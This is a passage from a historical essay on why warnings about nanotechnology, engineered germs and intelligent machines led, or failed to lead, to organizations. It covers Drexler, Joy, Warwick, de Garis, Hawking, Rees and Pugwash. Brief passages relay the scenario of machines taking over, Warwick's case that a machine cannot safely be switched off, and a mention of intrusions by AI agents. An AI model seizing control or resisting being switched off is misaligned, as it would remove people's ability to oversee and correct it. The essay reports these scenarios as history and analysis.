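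They also objected that Drexler had proposed a million operations a second, not a billion, and that machines running at Smalley's speed would overheat and fall apart. They were right about the figure, but at the slower speed a machine would copy itself in a thousand seconds. Sixty doublings would take about seventeen hours instead of a minute, which is still fast enough to worry anyone who feared gray goo.

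Drexler wrote Smalley two open letters in 2003, and *Chemical & Engineering News* printed a final exchange on December 1, two days before the nanotechnology law took effect. Smalley now accepted that something like a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but he said that ribosomes and the enzymes he knew of worked in water and could not make steel or a crystal of silicon. He asked what chemistry Drexler had in mind. Drexler answered that his machines would hold the molecules in position mechanically and would need neither enzymes nor water. Smalley replied that Drexler lived in a pretend world where atoms go wherever a computer program sends them.

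He ended by attacking Drexler's influence, writing, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had been reading essays by schoolchildren. About half of them believed in self-replicating nanorobots, and most of those who did were worried about them.

Neither man proved his case, since Drexler had no detailed design for an assembler and Smalley's examples did not show that every possible design must fail. The study that Congress had ordered came out in 2006. Its panel did not treat Smalley's objections as decisive or endorse Drexler's forecasts, and it recommended experiments. According to The New Atlantis, the government had still not funded any some years later.

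### How gray goo hurt the people who had warned of it

Historians and sociologists have tried to explain why Drexler's circle lost so badly when the technical argument was unresolved. A common answer is that officials and chemists thought gray goo would frighten the public into opposing their funding. Stanley Williams, a nanotechnology researcher at Hewlett-Packard, came close to saying this when he told Physics Today that "getting the public against nanotechnology is the biggest danger we face". He also said that nobody with half a brain took gray goo seriously.

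Bennett and Sarewitz suggested a further motive, though they admitted they were speculating. If nanobots could copy themselves out of control, it would be quite reasonable to give up some lines of research. Most scientists found that unthinkable, so they had to believe that such nanobots were impossible. If this is right, Joy's remedy left his supporters without work and also gave scientists a reason to deny that the danger existed.

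Drexler also blamed Joy, though he didn't accuse him of malice. In his book *Radical Abundance* he wrote that popular stories about tiny robots had already damaged his reputation, and that Joy "had inadvertently set me up for attack". The Foresight Institute says Smalley called Drexler's machines impossible because Joy's essay threatened government funding. Both accounts come from the side that lost the dispute, and Smalley may simply have believed his own chemical arguments. But his workshop remarks show that he had funding in mind, since he urged that a "nightmare dream" should not scare people away from nanotechnology and that the federal program should go forward.

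The historian Patrick McCray places the quarrel in a longer history, which the Foresight Institute's *A brief history of nanotechnology* retells. Officials liked to trace their program to a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman, although the talk attracted little attention until Drexler took up its ideas. Crediting Feynman gave the program a famous and uncontroversial founder. David Berube, who studies science communication, collected evidence that businesses worried nanotechnology would seem "spooky" and customers would stay away. A writer for The New Atlantis noted in 2004 that an industry spokesman dismissed Drexler's ideas as fantasies, while many of the politicians who voted for the funding thought it would pay for work on those ideas.

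Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, put more of the responsibility on magazines such as *Chemical & Engineering News*. They argue that editors recruited Drexler and Smalley to turn complicated uncertainties into a two-sided fight, which attracted readers and influenced policy. Their account makes the outcome look less like a plan by officials. It also suggests that publicity can harm a small group that hopes for it, because Drexler was worse off after making the cover of a major chemistry magazine.

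Drexler tried to distance himself from the idea of gray goo. In 2004 he said he wished he had never used the term, and with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology he published a paper arguing that nobody needed to build free-roaming replicators. The Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* describes his later design as a desktop machine about the size of a microwave oven. The new argument was stronger, but it came after the funding decisions. Drexler told Physics Today that young researchers were hearing that molecular manufacturing would "threaten their careers".

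The government's refusal to fund the work explains only part of the failure, though Foresight's supporters can say it meant that persistence never had a fair trial. Zyvex, a private company, set out in 1997 to build an assembler and failed, and nobody in the many other countries with nanotechnology programs built one either. *Techno-pipe dreams*, by the science writer Ball, presents the whole field in retrospect as a lesson in promises that did not come true. Professors were also indifferent to Yudkowsky and his colleagues, but AI kept improving whether or not anyone funded their work.

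### Germs that nobody could call impossible

Self-copying germs, unlike self-copying nanomachines, already existed, so scientists could not dismiss them as a fantasy. Biological weapons had a long history, and American officials were worried about them before Joy published his warning. In 1998 President Clinton read a thriller about a bioterrorist, asked experts whether it was realistic, and then sought more money for defenses. That year D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign that eradicated smallpox, founded a center for civilian biodefense at Johns Hopkins University.

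In September and October 2001, soon after the attacks on New York and Washington, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and two senators. Five people died and seventeen others fell ill. Federal spending on civilian biodefense rose from roughly $600 million in 2001 to about $4 billion in 2002, and stayed at several billion a year. That November the government put Henderson, who had about as much standing in his profession as anyone alive, in charge of a new office of public health preparedness. The anthrax letters were a focusing event, and the group he had founded was ready for it.

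The 2001 anthrax letters partly fit Joy's warning about what one person could do. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's own biodefense laboratory, had sent them alone. He died in 2008 before any trial, and a later scientific review found that analysis of the spores alone could not establish where they came from. If the FBI was right, the killer needed a government laboratory and years of training, unlike the stranger with a computer whom Joy had imagined. Joy's essay in *Wired* is not needed to explain why Congress then spent so much on biodefense.

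The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity looks more like something Joy had asked for. The government created it in response to a report dated 2004 by a National Academies committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink. The report listed seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed before anyone carried them out, such as making a vaccine useless or helping a germ to spread more easily. The committee wanted scientists to do most of the policing themselves. It had more immediate reasons to act than Joy's magazine article of 2000. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice, and in 2002 a team in New York State built a working polio virus from manufactured DNA. Joy had asked the American Academy of Arts and Sciences to take up his concerns, and its working group on biotechnology is the most likely route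 by which he influenced this field, though the connection is weak.

Joy returned to the subject in October 2005, after scientists published the genome of the flu virus that had killed perhaps 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. He and Kurzweil called the publication "extremely foolish" in the *New York Times*. They wanted scientific bodies to agree not to publish such genomes, and a crash program of defenses on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Kurzweil had called Joy's remedy totalitarian in 2000, but he had always accepted giving up particular dangerous things, and a single genome fit that description. The new advisory board, an official body that could weigh this kind of danger, had reviewed the research shortly before publication and approved it.

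Four months later, Kleiner Perkins announced the biodefense fund that Joy helped with, so he did some organizational work on the threat from germs, though not on those from nanomachines and robots. He did not regard the fund as an answer to his essay. In a talk excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk*, he asked whether technology against pandemics and other problems would solve the larger problem he had described in *Wired*, and said, "I'm afraid the answer is really no."

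Governments have since come closer to relinquishment in biology than in Joy's other two fields. From October 2014 to December 2017, the United States stopped funding certain experiments that might make influenza and two other respiratory viruses more dangerous. The pause followed experiments that made a bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, and then a series of alarming accidents at government laboratories. It was temporary and covered only research that the government paid for, but it shows that officials will sometimes stop a line of research when the danger is specific and they control the money.

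### One essay, three outcomes

| | Genetics | Nanotechnology | Intelligent machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous warning | Joy, 2000; Joy and Kurzweil, 2005 | Joy, 2000; Prince Charles, 2003 | Joy, 2000; Hawking, Musk and others from 2014 |
| Persistent group | Johns Hopkins center, from 1998 | Foresight Institute, from 1986 | Singularity Institute, from 2000 |
| Focusing event | Anthrax letters, 2001 | None; a bestselling novel in 2002 | ChatGPT, 2022; intrusions by AI agents, 2026 |
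| Technical progress | Fast throughout | Fast in new materials; no assembler | Slow at first, fast from about 2012 |
| Outcome | Billions for defense, an advisory board, a few limits on research | Ethics clauses in a law; no federal money for Drexler's machines | Little until 2014; now institutes, laws and paid researchers |

Joy's prominence cannot explain the differences between the columns, because it was the same in all three. His remedy was the same too, although for germs there was an alternative to it, since companies already knew how to make vaccines and drugs. Persistence explains the outcomes poorly, since the oldest of the three groups had the least success getting what it wanted. Technical progress fits the outcomes best. People could see what biologists were able to do in 2001 and what AI could do in 2022, but nobody has ever seen an assembler.

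Three cases are few to generalize from, and genetics is hard to compare with the other two. Biological weapons had killed people before anyone could engineer a virus, and the Army and the public health agencies already employed thousands of people who knew about germs. The largest increase in spending was also more a response to the 2001 anthrax attacks than to progress in the technology Joy feared, since anthrax is an old disease that needs no genetic engineering.

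## Other warnings by well-known scientists, with and without an organization

Like Joy, the well-known scientists Kevin Warwick, Hans Moravec, Hugo de Garis, Stephen Hawking and Martin Rees warned about intelligent machines between 1997 and 2003. If none of them started an organization either, Joy's failure to start one was ordinary, and explanations that depend on his particular remedy are somewhat weaker.

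With so few cases, it would be easy to classify them to suit a conclusion, so the criteria need to be set first. A person counts as prominent if the national press had covered them before the warning. A warning counts as having follow-through if an organization devoted to that danger, with staff or a budget, existed within five years, and its founders either included the person who gave the warning or named that person as a reason for founding it. The five-year limit is arbitrary, but it allows time to raise money, and after much longer it is hard to say that the warning led to the organization.

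### Moravec and Warwick

Moravec was already prominent when *Robot* came out in 1998, because newspapers had reviewed his earlier book, *Mind Children*. But *Robot* is only partly a warning, since Moravec thought taxes and laws could only delay machines from succeeding humans, and he did not much mind that they would. Joy quoted him as saying that humanity's main job in the twenty-first century would be to ensure that the robot industries kept cooperating. An institute could have worked on that, but in 2003 Moravec co-founded Seegrid, a company that makes self-driving vehicles for warehouses.

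Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, was more alarmed. In September 1995 he told the annual meeting of the British Association that intelligent machines could begin to take over the planet by the end of the next century. Connor (1995) reported the talk for the *Independent* in *Machines 'could take over planet'*. Warwick said people could not rely on robots to be "nice and generous" when people were not generous to less intelligent animals.

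Warwick's argument was closer to today's case for AI risk than Joy's was, and it did not involve self-replication, which was central to Joy's essay. In *Come in humans, your time is up*, Warwick (1997) argued that people dominate the Earth because of their intelligence, since many animals are stronger or faster. A more intelligent machine would therefore take their place, whether or not it was conscious. He also answered the objection that people could switch it off. In his example, two countries give intelligent machines control of their missiles. Each machine has a reason to fire first, the country with the more intelligent machine wins, and a country that switches its own machine off is defenseless.

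Warwick also had a remedy. According to the blurb for his 1997 book *March of the Machines*, he wanted an urgent treaty against the proliferation of such machines, and robots could become as intelligent as humans within ten years. Two years earlier, he had told the British Association that a computer able to match some human thinking was up to fifty years away.

By October 1999, Salon (1999) considered Warwick the futurist most likely to be quoted in the British news. In 1998 a doctor had put a chip under his skin that opened doors and switched on lights as he walked past. In February 2000 he was on the cover of *Wired*, two issues before Joy's essay, and that December he was due to give the Royal Institution's Christmas Lectures, a famous series for children. The committee of Britain's oldest and largest AI society decided it could no longer keep quiet, and Colton (2000) wrote *Cyborg off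 his Christmas tree* on its behalf. He wrote that Warwick was no spokesman for the field and that giving him such influence was "a danger to the public perception of science". He added that a badge on Warwick's shirt would have done the same job as the chip.

The committee was probably right about the chip. But it also explained that its members avoided predicting the long-term future of AI and worked instead on proving theorems and harmonizing melodies. The people best qualified to examine Warwick's warning therefore had a policy of not discussing its subject, and he would have needed those same people to staff an institute.

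Warwick did act on his warning. He believed that people had to enhance themselves to keep up with machines, and in March 2002 surgeons connected an array of 100 electrodes to a nerve in his left wrist. From New York, he used it to move a robot arm in Reading. But a research project on implants is not an organization devoted to the danger of intelligent machines, and he did not set up a group to campaign for the treaty, so by the rule his warning had no follow-through.

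### A brain builder's warning

De Garis, an Australian AI researcher, was trying to build the machine he warned about. In his first paper on the subject, *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), he predicted that brain-like computers would become the main issue in global politics in the twenty-first century. "Artilect" was his word for an artificial intellect far beyond a person's.

De Garis gave a fuller version of his warning in February 2001, in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* He expected humanity to divide into "Cosmists", who want to build artilects, and "Terrans", who fear that artilects would exterminate people. He predicted that the Terrans would eventually try to kill the Cosmists, because they would believe the survival of the species was at stake, and that the Cosmists would foresee this and arm themselves. Wars and purges had killed about 200 million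 people in the twentieth century, he noted, and he expected billions of deaths with the weapons of the late twenty-first century.

Hugo de Garis's laboratory in Brussels was then designing an artificial brain of nearly 100 million neurons, about a thousandth as many as a person has. He did not think that work on artificial brains should stop, because they would be too useful for the next thirty years or so. He admitted to being on both sides of the question of whether to build artilects (artificial intellects), and wrote that never building them would be a greater tragedy than losing the human species. *Hugo de Garis*, a profile on the website of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, compared him with Joy, whose work was only indirectly related to the dangers Joy feared, and called de Garis "a seething, bubbling mass of contradictions".

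De Garis wanted a debate and was trying to persuade the philosopher Peter Singer to write a book on the ethics of artilects. He bet that the subject would be on everyone's mind within a few years. His laboratory went bankrupt that same year. He published a book, *The Artilect War*, in 2005, and in 2008 he received a grant of 3 million yuan, about $436,000, to build an artificial brain in China. He retired in 2010.

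De Garis found an institution and a budget, but for building the brain. The Singularity Institute began with much the same ambition and less money, but it could turn to researching how to make such a machine safe. Because de Garis thought war was practically inevitable, he had little to research except the brain itself.

### Hawking's answer to a German magazine

The German magazine *Focus* interviewed Hawking, then among the most famous scientists alive, in 2001. The interviewer asked whether robots or genetically engineered people were more likely to succeed mankind. Hawking answered that genetic engineering could improve people but would be slow, because each change takes about eighteen years to show its effect, while computers double their speed and memory every eighteen months. Over eighteen years, that makes twelve doublings, or a gain of about four thousand times. "There is a real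 danger that computers will develop intelligence, and take over," he said. He thought people urgently needed direct connections between computers and the brain, which was also Warwick's remedy.

Newspapers mostly wrote about genetic engineering. The Independent began its report with Hawking's supposed claim that humans should be genetically engineered to keep ahead of computers, and mentioned wiring up computers as an alternative. Kurzweil's website asked Hawking for his original English words, and Angelica (2001) sent the correction, *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, to a mailing list on September 14, when probably few people were interested because the attacks on New York and Washington had happened three days earlier.

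Hawking repeated the remarks almost word for word to another interviewer in October, but no organization came of them. In 2014 he told the BBC much the same thing, and that time the discussion continued. He was already world-famous in 2001, so his fame can't explain the difference. By 2014 AI had improved, and several small groups existed to take up what he said, including a center in Cambridge that he advised. It is unclear from his two warnings which of these changes mattered more.

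### Rees and the taxi in Copenhagen

That center is the hardest case for the five-year rule. Its best-known founder, Martin Rees, was Britain's astronomer royal when he published *Our Final Century* in May 2003. He wrote that "the odds are no better than 50-50" that present civilization would survive to 2100. Tickell quoted the line in *A darker future for our pale blue dot* and replied that he had more faith in human good sense.

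Like Joy, Rees was worried mainly about what one person could do. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (Rees, 2003), an article published two weeks before the book, he imagined millions of people with a finger on the button of a doomsday machine, so that one irrational act or one error could kill everybody. But he doubted the world would get that far, just as nobody can build a very high house of cards. Long before then, he argued, millions of people would be able to cause harm on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks. Everyone would know that more attacks were coming and that nobody could prevent them, and society would decay. This argument is more careful than Joy's because it doesn't require technology that can cause extinction for things to go badly wrong.

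The article discusses engineered viruses and computer attacks but not machines that escape control, which the book did include. *End of the world?*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, listed superintelligent computers among the book's main hazards, along with engineered germs and runaway nanomachines. The reviewer put the risk of gray goo at zero, arguing that tiny machines that eat their surroundings and copy themselves already exist.

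Rees became president of the Royal Society in 2005 and could presumably have raised money for an institute, but for nine years he did not start one. The Cambridge center grew out of a taxi ride in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011, which the philosopher Huw Price shared with Jaan Tallinn, the Skype programmer whom Yudkowsky's essays had persuaded. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) recalled that Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Price had heard the idea before, but never from anyone "with their feet so firmly on the ground in the software business". Price was about to become the Bertrand Russell professor of philosophy at Cambridge and already knew Rees there, so he introduced Tallinn to Rees over dinner.

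They announced the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding. Price told the University of Cambridge that it was dangerous for the subject to seem like science fiction, because this kept people from investigating the risks seriously, and that Cambridge could give it "academic respectability". Over the next year, Tallinn paid the starting costs and a manager from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute ran the center part-time. *Existential Risk*, the University of Cambridge's account of the center's effects for a national assessment of research, lists April 2015 as the earliest start date for any of the center's own staff, twelve years after Rees's book.

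The same account credits the center with a parliamentary group on future generations and OpenAI's decision in 2019 to delay publishing some results. British universities' funding depends partly on such accounts, so they have an incentive to overstate their influence. The claim about the parliamentary group is better supported, because the group's coordinator said it would not exist without the center's research.

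By the rule, Rees's warning had no follow-through. It would have some under a ten-year limit, but that limit would also help Joy's case, because his firm announced its $200 million biodefense fund just under six years after his essay. No time limit can show that the book led to the center. Price acted because of what Tallinn said in the taxi. He went to Rees because Rees was still known for the subject eight years after writing about it, so the warning remained of some use to someone else.

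### The precedent Joy chose

Joy hoped that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences would extend the work of the Pugwash Conferences to the new dangers he described. Those conferences also grew out of a warning by famous people. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote a statement on the danger of hydrogen bombs, and Albert Einstein signed it a few days before he died. According to the University of Bristol, eleven scientists signed it, most of them Nobel laureates. The youngest was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds.

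The Russell-Einstein Manifesto asked governments to find peaceful ways of settling their disputes. It also asked scientists to meet and assess the danger. The second request was much easier to fulfill, and it gave the signatories something to do next.

Even so, the meeting took two years to arrange. The organizers planned to hold it in Delhi in December 1956 but canceled after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, according to The Caravan. Russell then accepted an offer from Cyrus Eaton, a rich businessman, to pay for a meeting in Eaton's birthplace, the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia. Twenty-two scientists from both sides of the Cold War attended in July 1957. They set up a committee to arrange further meetings. National groups followed, and there are now groups in over 30 countries, according to British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?* Members took part as individuals and talked in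 private, so a Soviet and an American physicist could try out an idea that neither government had approved.

Rotblat was secretary general until 1973 and remained at the center of the organization for decades. The conferences were short of money for much of this time, particularly after the scientists broke with Eaton, whose political activities embarrassed them. In 1995 Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize. Russell and Einstein had supplied the fame and Eaton the first money, but Rotblat did most of the organizing. Joy would have needed to find someone to do that work for his own cause, or to do it himself.

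### What Pugwash achieved

People credit the conferences with contributing to several arms-control treaties, but they do not all name the same ones. British Pugwash's *Pugwash history* names the partial test ban of 1963 and the non-proliferation treaty of 1968. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who wrote the most detailed study of Pugwash in the Soviet Union, emphasized the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded MIRI, commissioned a literature review from the historian Paul Rubinson, who found fairly strong evidence that the conferences played a role in the treaties of 1963 and 1972.

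Such influence is hard to measure. In 1962, for example, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting proposed sealed, unmanned seismic stations that could detect underground nuclear tests, and the Soviet government took up the idea in negotiations. The scientists plainly influenced the talks, but perhaps not the 1963 treaty, which permitted underground tests and so made the stations unnecessary.

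Historians agree that Pugwash gave scientists from the two sides a rare chance to talk, but they are more cautious about its effect on policy. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, conclude that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may have influenced governments directly. They note that many relevant documents are still classified and that people close to the organization wrote several of the existing accounts. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, adds that the meetings were private and that Pugwash has no institutional archive. Hostile writers have treated Western scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in a book about the organization, describe its impact on world politics as "modest" compared with its reputation.

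### Sorting the cases

The table below shows the results of applying the rule. It also includes four earlier cases: D. A. Henderson's biodefense center at Johns Hopkins and three groups founded by people who were little known at the time.

| | Body within five years | No body within five years |
|---|---|---|
| **Prominent before the warning** | Russell and Einstein, 1955 (Pugwash); Henderson, 1998 (Johns Hopkins center) | Warwick, 1997; Moravec, 1998; Joy, 2000; Hawking, 2001; Rees, 2003 |
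| **Not prominent** | Drexler, 1986 (Foresight Institute); Yudkowsky, 2001 (Singularity Institute); Treder and Phoenix, 2002 (Center for Responsible Nanotechnology) | De Garis, 1990 |

De Garis would move up a row if his warning dated from 2001, because *Wired* and the BBC had reported on him by then. Warwick's place is also doubtful because some of the coverage that made him prominent before his book came out was about the same warning.

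Joy was typical. Five prominent people warned about intelligent machines within about six years, and none of them had an organization devoted to the danger five years later. They proposed very different remedies, including a treaty, taxes and brain implants, so relinquishment cannot fully explain why Joy's warning went no further. Press coverage lasted from a few days for Hawking to years for Warwick. Only Rees's warning later contributed to an organization, which also needed Tallinn's money and Price's initiative.

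The prominent people who did have an organization achieved more. Pugwash has lasted nearly seventy years, and Henderson's center was ready when someone mailed anthrax in 2001. Little-known founders had mixed results. The Singularity Institute became influential, the Foresight Institute lost its argument over federal money, and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology faded away. Starting an organization apparently helped founders more if they were already famous, though two cases are very little evidence.

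Obscure people who gave a warning and founded nothing must be the largest group by far, yet de Garis is the only one in the table, and people remember him for his lurid predictions. The famous cases are also selected, because reporters and historians retell warnings that came true or were at least entertaining. A fairer study would take every scientist whose warning about a technology appeared in one newspaper over a few years and check what each had founded five years later. It would also need a measure of success other than a surviving organization, since that measure favors people who founded one.

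The two prominent successes both had an organization, but they also concerned dangers that already existed. Russell warned about hydrogen bombs and Henderson about anthrax, while the machines that Joy and the others feared had not yet been built. Donors and colleagues may be more willing to join an organization that deals with a danger they can see. Joy thought that Pugwash had started about fifteen years too late, but by 1957 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs, and Rotblat did not have to persuade the scientists he invited that the weapons were real.
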